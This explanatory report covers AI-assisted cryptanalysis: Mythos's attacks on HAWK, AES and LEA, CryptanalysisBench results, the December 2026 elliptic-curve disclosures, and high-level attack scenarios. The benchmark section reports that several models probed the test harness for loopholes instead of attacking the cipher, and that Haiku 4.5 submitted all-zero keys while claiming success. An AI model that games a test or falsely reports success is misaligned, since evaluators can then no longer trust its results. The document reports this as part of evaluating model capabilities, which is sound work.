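*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes how to find the extra symmetry. HAWK stores its coordinates as the coefficients of polynomials, such as 3 + 2z − z². Replacing z with −z reverses the sign of every odd power, which gives 3 − 2z − z². Doing this throughout the secret key would produce a second key, and a particular matrix would convert the original key into the second. The attacker knows neither key, but the matrix satisfies equations that contain only public numbers. The solutions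 to these equations form a new lattice with 256 dimensions, and the matrix is one of its 258 shortest vectors. The attacker searches for the short vectors, then checks which entries are odd and which are even to identify the matrix and its negative. The matrix supplies the extra symmetry, which van Gent and Pulles's method then uses to recover the secret key.

Earlier attacks on related schemes had used a different sign change, called complex conjugation. Straznickas and Weis note that NIST's latest status report had said existing techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK's number system.

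| Version | Dimensions of the largest search, before and after | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2^62 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The HAWK-256 figures are not directly comparable with the others because they count the steps in a single search, while the others count logic gates for the whole attack. Anthropic's announcement gives the earlier HAWK-256 figure as 2^64. For HAWK-512, the paper also gives a less rigorous estimate of about 2^81. Even at that estimate, the attack is impractical. The designers proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for real use and HAWK-256 as a challenge for cryptanalysts.

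Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem as agents, with mathematical software and a library of published papers. According to Anthropic, two of them came up with the key idea. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed they had an attack. The 60 hours of work cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

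Mythos also wrote a program that tests the result by recovering a key, signing a message with it, and checking the signature with HAWK's official software. On one processor core, the attack took 0.7 seconds against a version a sixteenth the size of HAWK-256 and 8.6 minutes against a version half its size. Every attempt on HAWK-256 itself succeeded.

One Anthropic researcher directed the work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Straznickas and Weis say the human contribution was mainly directing, organising and verifying. They also thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier work properly, which they say is harder when an AI model has done the research.

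The HAWK team withdrew the scheme from NIST's contest the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security, but The Hacker News reports that the team thought this would make the scheme uncompetitive.

People close to HAWK regard Mythos's contribution as the last step in a longer effort. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than finishing. Van Gent now thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, although knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find. Matthew Green (2026) likewise points out on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and he thinks AI models excel at this kind of thorough work with known tools.

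The result may still be impressive. Van Gent and Pulles's paper and a 2023 algorithm by Ducas, which the attack also uses, were both public. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, and the people best placed to combine the two had not done so. The attack is therefore good evidence that a model can absorb a specialised literature and find what is missing from it. It is weaker evidence that a model can start a new line of research, because van Gent and Pulles had already started this one.

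### Seven rounds of AES

The attack on AES in Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* also builds on earlier human work, an attack published in 2013. In the basic method, the attacker encrypts 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which has a different value in each. After four rounds, the attacker looks at a single byte of each result, which gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them, which the attacker computes in advance and stores in a table.

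A seven-round cipher has three more rounds outside this four-round core. The attacker guesses the nine bytes of key material needed to undo them, computes the list, and looks it up in the table. If it is there, the guess is almost certainly right. Each byte the attacker avoids guessing cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256.

In 2010, three cryptographers noticed that one unknown byte changes only the order of the values in the list. They stored only how often each value appeared, so the byte no longer mattered. Mythos found a way to do something similar for another byte, which changes the values themselves.

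As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose the unknown byte multiplies every number in a list by one amount and then adds another. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 turns the list 2, 5, 11 into 9, 21, 45. In both lists, the gap between the first and last numbers is three times the gap between the first and second, because (11 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2) and (45 − 9) ÷ (21 − 9) both equal 3. An attacker who stores such ratios doesn't need to know the multiplier or the added number. Mythos's version, which it named the Möbius Bridge, uses more complicated ratios and a special arithmetic for bytes. It works because the designers of AES defined the cipher's main substitution table by a formula.

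At first, computing the ratios took so long that it cancelled out the saving. Mythos found several shortcuts, which brought the work down from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how the operations are counted. This is the 200- to 800-fold improvement that Anthropic announced. The attack still needs as many chosen plaintexts as before, so it remains useless in practice.

Part of the difficulty was getting Mythos to try. In its first runs, it reported that nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. Mythos then rewrote its working setup to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six-round AES. The researcher asked for seven rounds, and over the next three days sent only three substantive messages, which told Mythos to stop looking for easy attacks and not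 to switch to another cipher.

Anthropic (2026) also released a record of the model's reasoning in the decisive session. In that session, an agent in the role of "inventor" read reports and criticisms from earlier agents, proposed and rejected several transformations, and arrived at the Möbius Bridge. It tested the idea with algebra and experiments, then wrote a report for later agents, who refined the attack over the following days. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a commentary on the result, points out that the model did not decide by itself to study AES or to publish anything, and that it would have given up or changed the subject if left alone.

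People took much longer to check the result than the model took to find it. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^89 operations, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. They had a computer-checked proof that the attack would reject wrong keys, ran the complete method on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, and timed the steps on the real seven-round cipher. Green is still unsure how much of the improvement would hold in a real run. On this view, checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look right than at producing correct ones.

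Attacks that run to completion avoid this problem. To test Mythos's attack on 13-round LEA, for example, Anthropic can pick a random key and see whether the program finds it. Anthropic was still working out exactly how many messages the attack needs and why some keys are harder to recover. The company also reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher.

### CryptanalysisBench

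Anthropic chose which of its results to publish, so the attacks on HAWK, AES and LEA don't show how often a model fails. CryptanalysisBench, a test that academic cryptographers built with Anthropic researchers, includes failures in its results. Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 schemes, mostly losing entries from four NIST competitions. The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes, and the team could find no such attack for all but a few of them. Most of these are probably too strong to break at full size, so the test also includes up to three weakened versions of each. A separate challenge set covers widely used ciphers, such as seven-round AES, at the limit of what cryptanalysts can attack even in theory.

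Each task is a security game. The model gets the scheme's source code and works on one computer system, while a separate system holds the secret key and answers only permitted requests, such as encrypting a message. The model must submit a program that wins without further help, for instance by recovering the key or forging a signature. The benchmark then runs the program against new keys. In some games, the program must work out which of two messages was encrypted. A random guess is right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about one time in a thousand.

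The team gave each model two attempts at every task, with two hours per attempt. The models came from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5), OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and the Chinese company Z.ai (GLM-5.2).

| Model | First-tier schemes broken, out of 49 | Second-tier schemes broken at full strength | Second-tier schemes broken in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
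| Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

In the first tier, about 78% of each model's successes exploited a flaw in the scheme's design. Most of the others exploited bugs in the sample code. When a model failed, it had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time before producing a working program. No model broke SIKE in two hours, for example. With sixteen hours per task, Mythos 5 carried out Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE in just under nine, and its first-tier total rose to 47. Older models did far worse. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, broke nothing and sometimes submitted an all-zero key and reported success.

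In the second tier's full-strength results, the five models together broke 14 different schemes. Ten of those attacks relied on programming errors and two on gaps in the written specification, so the results are less alarming than they look. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design, and the team believes that nobody had published either flaw before.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack on the 128-bit version of SpoC, a symmetric scheme for small devices that encrypts data and detects tampering. SpoC normally begins by scrambling the key together with some starting values, but the 128-bit version skips this step when there is no data to process. Both models had the attacker request the encryption of an empty message and of a message one block long. Together, the two results reveal the scheme's entire internal state after a single scrambling step.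 That step is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards to recover the key.

KINDI is a public-key scheme for agreeing on secret keys. A common attack on such schemes is to send the recipient slightly altered messages and watch how the recipient's system reacts. Designers usually prevent this by having the recipient re-encrypt the decrypted result and compare it with the message that arrived. KINDI omits this check to save time. Its designers argued in a published proof that the check was unnecessary because only one encrypted message could decrypt to a given key. Mythos 5 showed that a slightly altered message can still decrypt to the same key, and used the system's reactions to recover the recipient's private key.

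The models mostly used textbook methods on the weakened versions, and they broke far fewer schemes at harder settings. Excluding successes that came from the team's mistakes in weakening a scheme, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes at the easiest setting and about eight at the hardest. The other models each broke about one at the hardest setting.

Models could have memorised published attacks on first-tier schemes. The team couldn't rule this out, and in one case Mythos 5 wrote that a scheme "was broken, known attacks exist" before starting to analyse it from scratch. For a cleaner test, the team used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, after the disclosed training cutoffs of all the models tested. The attack exploits the use of the same secret with many different public values, and it becomes harder as the number of values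 falls.

Four of the six models the team tried recovered the secret in at least one setting. Two did so with as few as 25 values, by combining pairs of equations in a way the published attack doesn't use. None succeeded with 15 or 11 values, which are enough for the published attack, and none rediscovered its main method. So the models can work out attacks they have not read about, but on this scheme they fell well short of the best human work.

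When a scheme seemed secure, most of the models looked for loopholes in the test itself, for instance by sending the other system oddly formatted requests. A factoring program could never do this. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent, while Opus 4.8 usually tried a real attack and then reported that it had failed. None of the models found a loophole, and finding one would have required skills closer to hacking than to cryptanalysis.

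### The disclosures of November and December 2026

At the end of 2026, news reports often confused two sets of findings. Anthropic published the first set on November 30 in its papers on lattice cryptography, which include an impractical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries that affect cryptography already in use. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had reported these weaknesses to the government. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not name any scheme in the statement.

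*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the problem lies only in a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources say that an attacker would not need a quantum computer, that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. Replication doesn't fit easily with the companies' claim to have found the weaknesses separately, since a result is easier to repeat when one knows that it exists.

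It is unclear what the weaker version is. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it means curves with 256-bit keys. The NSA's interim advice still permits the methods on a list from 2015, when the agency dropped a popular 256-bit curve. Wang also suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since then. Both ideas are speculation, but the first would matter greatly if true, because 256-bit curves were the default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp for years. Wang says the discovery does not affect RSA, but Cloudflare's Matthew Prince advised people to assume that it does.

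The December discovery is probably far more important for internet security than the attack on HAWK, but it shows less about what AI models can do. Outsiders don't know how long the models worked, what instructions they received, or how much of the idea was already in the literature. They can check all of this for the HAWK attack, at least in outline.

### Why public-key schemes are more exposed

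Elliptic-curve cryptography and HAWK are both forms of public-key cryptography, the area where Green had expected AI to make the most progress. Public-key schemes rest on a handful of mathematical problems, and Green argues that too few researchers have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, even on RSA. Symmetric ciphers, by contrast, are deliberately messy. Green compares designing one to driving a tractor into quicksand and then covering it with cement, and there is no reason to think that many more hours of machine intelligence would untangle the result.

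Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, goes further, predicting that language models won't break any established symmetric scheme. Aumasson helped design BLAKE3, a widely used symmetric algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of data. BLAKE3 mixes ordinary addition with bit-by-bit operations because each destroys patterns that the other would preserve. The calculation has no simpler description that a mathematician could exploit. Aumasson adds that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers trace how small differences in the input spread, an approach people have already explored extensively.

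Bruce Schneier is more cautious. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), he calls the results early but "definitely something to watch", and he doesn't say which kind of scheme is at greater risk.

The results on HAWK and AES fit Green's and Aumasson's view. Mythos reduced the work of attacking HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion (2^42). On a version of AES with three rounds removed, it reduced the work by a factor of a few hundred. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be more significant than the attack itself.

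The distinction has exceptions, though. The Möbius Bridge works because part of AES has a neat algebraic structure. LEA has much less of this structure, since it is built from the same kinds of operations as BLAKE3, yet Mythos made an attack on 13 of its rounds practical. SpoC is also symmetric, and an attack broke its full version by exploiting how it handled empty messages, regardless of how well it scrambled everything else.

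Aumasson's prediction covers only established schemes, so these cases don't refute it. But they suggest that the amount of expert attention a scheme has received matters as well as its type. Experts have spent thousands of hours attacking AES and far fewer attacking SpoC. Anthropic similarly warns that many ciphers in modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

### The model and the attack program

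The same model found an algebraic symmetry in HAWK, a shortcut for AES and a practical attack on reduced LEA. It wasn't retrained in between, whereas Gohr's model would have needed retraining for each new cipher. The model is general in this sense, but the attacks it produces work only on narrow targets. Anthropic's HAWK program rejects even HAWK-512 keys, although the same mathematics applies to them. Every winning entry in CryptanalysisBench is also a program for one scheme, and the model plays no part in the attack after submitting the program.

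An attack is much easier to use than to discover. Finding the HAWK attack required an expensive run of a model that few people could use, but carrying it out takes one command, a powerful server and a few hours. The user doesn't need access to Mythos or any knowledge of lattices. Attacks found by cryptographers have always worked this way too. For example, anyone can run a published program against SIKE without understanding Kani's theorem.

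Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards can prevent a discovery, but they have no effect on an attack program that already exists. Anthropic could release its HAWK code safely because nobody relied on HAWK-256, but the companies have kept the methods for the December weaknesses secret.

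A successful attack therefore also reveals little about the attacker's abilities. If a criminal group started forging signatures from a broken scheme, investigators could not infer from the forgeries alone that the group had a model like Mythos. It might only have a copy of someone else's program and be unable to find another weakness.

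## If widely used cryptography were broken, what could an attacker do?

Suppose someone has a program that takes any elliptic-curve public key and returns the private key within seconds. Nobody has published such a program, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 may fall far short of one. But it is roughly what people feared that month, and it is a good test of the claim that breaking cryptography gives attackers what they need.

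The program would break key agreement and signatures that use elliptic curves, but the value of each recovered key depends on what the key is for and what else the attacker has.

### Web connections

If key agreement is broken, an eavesdropper with a copy of a connection's traffic can work out the shared secret and read everything sent. The AES encryption protecting the data is still sound, but the eavesdropper now has its key. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider, or an intelligence agency that taps the cable can copy the traffic, but a criminal on another continent usually can't.

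If signatures fail, an attacker can alter messages as well as read them. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes how an attacker between a browser and a server can agree on a separate key with each and re-encrypt the messages that pass. Normally the browser would detect this, because the attacker can't sign as the server. With a bank's private key, the attacker can sign as the bank, and can then collect passwords or change the account number on a payment. But the attacker must be on the network path during the connection and able to alter the traffic. That might mean running a rogue Wi-Fi network, taking over a router, or tampering with the directory that turns web addresses into network locations. The program does little to help with any of these.

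GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum key agreement, which protects against eavesdropping but not impersonation. An attacker who has a bank's private key can pose as the bank without breaking ML-KEM, the post-quantum key exchange, because the browser will carry out that exchange with the attacker.

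### Stored traffic and forward secrecy

An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a break becomes available. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the NSA believes adversaries are already doing this. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that upgrading encryption later won't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

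How much of a recording the attacker can read depends partly on how the browser and the bank set up the connection's keys. In older versions of the TLS protocol, the browser often chose a secret and sent it encrypted under the bank's long-term RSA key. Anyone who later stole or computed that key could decrypt every such connection they had recorded. In TLS 1.3, the browser and the bank instead pick new private numbers for each connection, like the 3 and 9 in the toy key agreement, and delete them afterwards. The bank uses its long-term key only for signing, so a thief who steals it can't use it to decrypt past connections, a property called forward secrecy. According to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol with the same key exchange, carried almost 94% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served in the third quarter of 2026.

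Forward secrecy protects against stolen keys but not against a mathematical break of the key agreement. The recording contains the public numbers (10 and 11 in the toy example), and the attacker can compute the private numbers from them. But the attacker must repeat this for every connection, so the amount of computation needed per key matters a great deal.

Suppose breaking each elliptic-curve key took as much computing as breaking a HAWK-256 key, which takes 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If a bank's website received a million connections a day, decrypting them all would take about 154,000 servers running continuously. An agency with 100 servers could decrypt about 650 connections a day, so it would need a way to identify the ones worth decrypting. Recovering the key in the bank's certificate would take one server less than four hours. An attacker on a small budget would therefore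 target the certificate key, which would let them impersonate the site until the certificate expires but, because of forward secrecy, would not let them decrypt recorded connections.

Decrypted recordings of past traffic can be extremely valuable for espionage, and they may contain passwords that still work. But reading them doesn't change anything on the victim's network, so an attacker who wants to cause damage has to use what the recordings reveal in another attack.

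### Logjam

In 2015 a team of computer scientists from France and the United States showed that breaking each key can take far less computation when many people use the same numbers. In the toy key agreement, both sides publicly agreed on the prime number 23. Real servers used much longer primes, but many of them used the same one. Nearly all the work of attacking this kind of key agreement with the number field sieve depends only on the prime. The team spent a week on one 512-bit prime, using thousands of processor cores. They then needed only about a minute to recover the secret of any connection that used that prime.

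Primes this short were left over from 1990s US export rules, and modern browsers didn't request them. But a flaw in TLS let an attacker force a connection to use them by changing the browser's opening message into a request for the weak version. The server's signature didn't cover this part of the exchange, so the browser accepted the weak prime as the server's own choice. The team named the attack Logjam and estimated that it would work on connections to about 7% of the most popular secure websites. Browser makers responded by blocking short primes.

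The results of Logjam's week-long computation were useful only to an attacker who could already intercept and alter traffic on the network path.

The team also estimated that a government could afford the same computation for a 1,024-bit prime. Doing it for the most common such prime would have allowed passive eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure websites. Doing it for a second prime would have allowed eavesdropping on connections to about two-thirds of the servers for one common type of virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link many employees use to reach their office network. The team noted that leaked NSA documents about reading VPN traffic were consistent with the agency having done such a computation. If it had, the computation was useful because the agency was already collecting the traffic.

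Elliptic-curve cryptography is similar, because most of the internet uses the same few curves. A new attack might need one large computation for each curve and then very little work for each key, or it might need the same amount of work for every key. Nobody outside a small group knows which is true of the December weaknesses.

### Remote login

Administrators often log in to servers with a program called SSH. The user keeps a private key, and the server stores a list of the public keys it accepts. An attacker who recovers a user's private key can log in as that user without intercepting any traffic.

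To log in to a server as one of its users over SSH, the attacker first needs that user's public key, which login servers don't normally publish. Some keys are easy to find elsewhere. For example, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, shows its users' SSH public keys to anyone. The attacker must then find a server that accepts the key and reach it over the internet. Many organisations allow such logins only from inside their own network or also require a one-time code.

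Single sign-on systems are more exposed. An employee logs in once to a central service, which issues a signed token that other programs accept as proof of identity. Those programs need the service's public key to check the tokens, so the service publishes it. An attacker who could compute the private key from the public key could forge a token for any employee.

In 2023, hackers obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens, which let them read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. They didn't get the key by breaking cryptography, but a key obtained that way would have worked equally well. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, so to get into business accounts the hackers also relied on a mistake in how Microsoft's software checked tokens.

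### Software updates and Flame

An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's signature on a software update would still have to write the malicious update and then deliver it by taking over the manufacturer's update server, intercepting the device's request for updates, or getting someone to install it by hand.

The best-known example of attackers using a mathematical break in this way is Flame, an espionage program that security researchers disclosed in May 2012. Flame infected computers, mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and recorded keystrokes, screenshots and nearby conversations. The Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed it.

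The break was in MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file of any length to a 128-bit fingerprint. Signature schemes sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. Researchers first published pairs of files with matching MD5 fingerprints in 2004, and in 2008 a team used the weakness to forge a certificate that let them issue trusted certificates for any website.

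Microsoft still had a licensing service that automatically issued certificates signed with MD5. Flame's developers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint. One was harmless, and the service would sign it on request. The other allowed its holder to sign Windows software. Once the service had signed the first, they copied Microsoft's signature to the second. To make the fingerprints match, they had to predict the serial number and time that the service would write into the first certificate.

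The forged certificate helped Flame spread between computers on the same local network. An infected machine got the others to send their web requests through it. When one of them checked for Windows updates, the infected machine replied with a program that carried the forged signature, which even a fully updated copy of Windows would accept and install.

The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed Flame's forged certificate and found that the developers had used an unpublished form of the MD5 attack, so they must have had skilled cryptanalysts. But the forged signature solved only one problem in a much larger operation. The operators had to get Flame onto the first computer in each network by other means. They also needed the spying software, servers to collect the stolen data, and people to decide what was worth stealing.

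### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin comes closest to a case where breaking the cryptography would be enough by itself. The signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments rely on elliptic curves, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes. Bitcoin's record of payments is public, and anyone can submit a new payment. A thief who recovered an owner's private key could sign a payment to themselves, and the network would treat it as genuine. The thief wouldn't need to intercept traffic, write malicious software or know anything about the owner.

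Even so, the program needs a public key to start from. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a fingerprint of the public key, which stays hidden until the owner first spends from the address. Coins from Bitcoin's first years often sit at addresses that show the full key. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets, inactive since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address hours after the US government's warning on December 2.

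At that week's price of around $44,000 per bitcoin, each of those wallets held about $2.2 million. An attack that cost $1 million per key would be too expensive for reading ordinary web traffic, but it could still make a profit on these wallets. The thief would then have to turn the coins into money without getting caught. Theft on this scale would be serious, but it wouldn't give the thief access to anyone's network.

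### The water utility

Suppose the attacker who wants to reach the pump controllers at a town's water utility has the program but no other skill. Assume also, in the attacker's favor, that the utility uses elliptic-curve keys wherever it can. In practice it would probably use RSA in many places, where the program would not work.

| Stage | What the program provides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Nothing | Choosing a utility and learning which machines, software and staff it has |
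| Entry | The key of the utility's remote-access server, or an engineer's login key if the public key is available | Intercepting an engineer's connection, or finding a server that accepts the engineer's key |
| Gaining privileges | Forged login tokens, if the utility uses them | Knowing which account to imitate, and getting past Windows logins that rely on passwords and symmetric keys |
| Moving through the network | Keys for connections between servers | Finding a route to the pump controllers through firewalls that block traffic regardless of its encryption |
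| Causing an effect | The manufacturer's signature on an update, if the controllers check for one | Writing the update, or knowing which commands would do damage |

The program doesn't fully solve any of the five stages, but with some luck it could solve most of the entry stage. Suppose an engineer uses the same SSH key for GitHub and for work, and the utility has a server that accepts this key from anywhere on the internet. The attacker could download the public key from GitHub, run the program to recover the private key, and log in. That would be a serious breach, but a stolen password could have given the same access, and an attacker with no other skills wouldn't know what to do next on an unfamiliar machine.

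The last stage of an attack on a plant may not involve any cryptography. Many industrial controllers execute commands from any machine that can reach them, without checking a signature. The difficulty is working out which of several hundred numbered settings controls a pump and which value would cause damage before an operator intervened, and no private key contains this information.

The same program would help a team far more if it already had the remaining skills. The team could log in as real employees, so the utility's records would show nothing unusual, and could sign its own updates for the controllers. It would not have to find a software flaw or trick an employee at each step.

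### One break against many targets

This example may understate the danger because it involves a single target. A skilled hacking team has to break into each organisation separately because their software and weaknesses differ. A break of elliptic-curve cryptography would simultaneously affect every organisation that uses it, including those with careful staff and perfect software. Replacing a scheme has historically taken 10 to 20 years, so the attacker would also have plenty of time. A government with only this capability and access to the cables carrying its targets' traffic might learn more than the best hacking team in the world.

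Secrecy would make this worse. AI Frontiers argues that intelligence agencies have usually kept such discoveries secret, so the public might never learn that it needed to change anything. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the NSA says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, yet the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies reported.

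The argument is largely right for espionage. A government that taps cables already has the traffic, and it has analysts to choose what to decrypt and interpret the results. Decrypting recorded traffic also leaves no trace on the victim's systems, so the government could keep doing it for years.

The argument is weaker for sabotage, because an attacker would still need to find a route to the controllers at each water utility and study each plant. Forged signatures also leave evidence. Once researchers had found Flame's certificate, Stevens could work out what kind of attack had produced it, and Microsoft quickly blocked the certificates involved. A government that had secretly broken the cryptography would therefore have good reason to use forged updates rarely, against important targets.

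The argument also depends on the cable taps, analysts and planners the government already had, which make the tool so dangerous. So some attackers can do more harm with a specialised tool than others do with broad hacking skill, but this doesn't mean that whoever built the tool can carry out an intrusion.

### The US notices of December 2, 2026

Two notices from US agencies on the same day gave different impressions of how urgent the danger was. In one, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because the AI companies' discoveries added to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies told the public that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

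The cost per key might explain the difference. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the attack may be barely practical, so that only a few organisations could afford it for now. Like Wang, Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves.

Hurst is less sure, because the NSA had recommended RSA and a larger, 384-bit curve before any of these discoveries. He thinks the agency may only want slow-moving organisations to get started. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports an unnamed source's claim that P-256, the most common of the 256-bit curves, is broken. But Schneier means "broken" in the academic sense and thinks the break almost certainly doesn't expose working systems.

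If Valsorda is right about the cost, governments would benefit first, and they would probably attack a few valuable signing keys and selected recordings. Ordinary criminals would have to wait for a cheaper version of the attack. Cryptocurrency could be an exception, since a single key can be worth millions.

### How far the replacement has come

Some parts of the internet are replacing their cryptography faster than the historical 10 to 20 years. NIST published ML-KEM in August 2024, and by October 2025 more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. Including automated traffic, the share of requests rose from 32% to 57% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker. The change was fast because a few browser makers and large network companies control both ends of most web connections. As a result, breaking elliptic-curve cryptography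 would expose much less of the web traffic recorded today than of the traffic recorded two years ago.

Signatures are much harder to replace. A browser trusts a website because a chain of certificates leads back to a root, a public key that came with the browser or operating system. As Hurst explains, an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root can deceive any device that still trusts it, even if the device also trusts a new post-quantum root. Protection is complete only when every vulnerable root is removed, but removing a root cuts off every website and device that still depends on it.

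Long-lived equipment is probably the biggest problem. Pump controllers, satellites and pacemakers can stay in service for many years. Manufacturers sometimes build the method for checking updates into the hardware, so changing it requires replacing a circuit board. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without weakening security or interrupting operations, and Privacy International considers it particularly important for devices with embedded computers. Few utilities can add it to equipment already installed.

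Even simple changes can take many years. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of signatures for the internet's directory of addresses. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, but almost seventeen years later, NIST could still find federal web addresses without it.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward by two years because of AI-assisted research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done something similar.

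| Organisation | Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From January 1, 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate | End of March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Complete its whole transition | End of 2027 |
| Google | Complete its transition | 2029 |
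| US federal government | Complete its transition | 2030 |
| UK organisations with critical systems or high-value data | Finish the most important work | January 1, 2031 |

Replacing broken cryptography in a hurry can take important systems offline, so a break could disrupt infrastructure even if nobody used it in an attack. Soghoian compares the likely rush to the repairs before 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored years as two digits, except that they would not have years to plan and test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that most organisations make a measured transition while improving their security in general.

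Valsorda wants the transition to come before all other cryptography work, but also thinks ordinary software flaws that let attackers run programs on other people's machines may still matter more.

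## How do attackers reach networks and infrastructure without breaking cryptography?

Security specialists often repeat a remark by Adi Shamir, co-inventor of RSA: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) copied the wording from Shamir's slides, which seem to come from a lecture marking his 2002 Turing Award. In the slides, Shamir also predicted that AES would stay secure, that some public-key schemes and key sizes would fall within a few years, and that security outside cryptography would "remain a mess".

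Shamir later made the point more strongly, saying at a 2015 conference that cryptography won't be broken, it will be bypassed, according to Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*. That version was already false, because the spying program Flame had relied on a mathematical break of MD5 several years earlier. The original wording included "typically", so Flame doesn't contradict it.

"Bypassed" is also a broad term. The abstract of Shamir's 2012 Georgia Tech lecture, *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken*, describes physical attacks on devices that run mathematically sound schemes. Someone who works out a key from a chip's power consumption has defeated that chip's encryption without solving the mathematical problem behind it.

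The remark is one expert's generalisation from experience. Since then, security companies have counted how thousands of intrusions began.

### How intrusions begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate breaches, supplied the cases. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, carried out during 2025.

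| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Deceptive emails or other messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (by voice) |
| Using stolen passwords or other login details | 13% | 9% |
| Taking over another group's foothold | Not listed | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | Not listed | 8% |
| Insiders | Excluded | 6% |
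| Breaking into a supplier first | Counted differently | 5% |

Neither company lists breaking a cryptographic scheme as a way in. Mandiant puts the remaining 13% of its cases under "other", which includes tampering with software before it reaches the customer and guessing passwords by trial and error.

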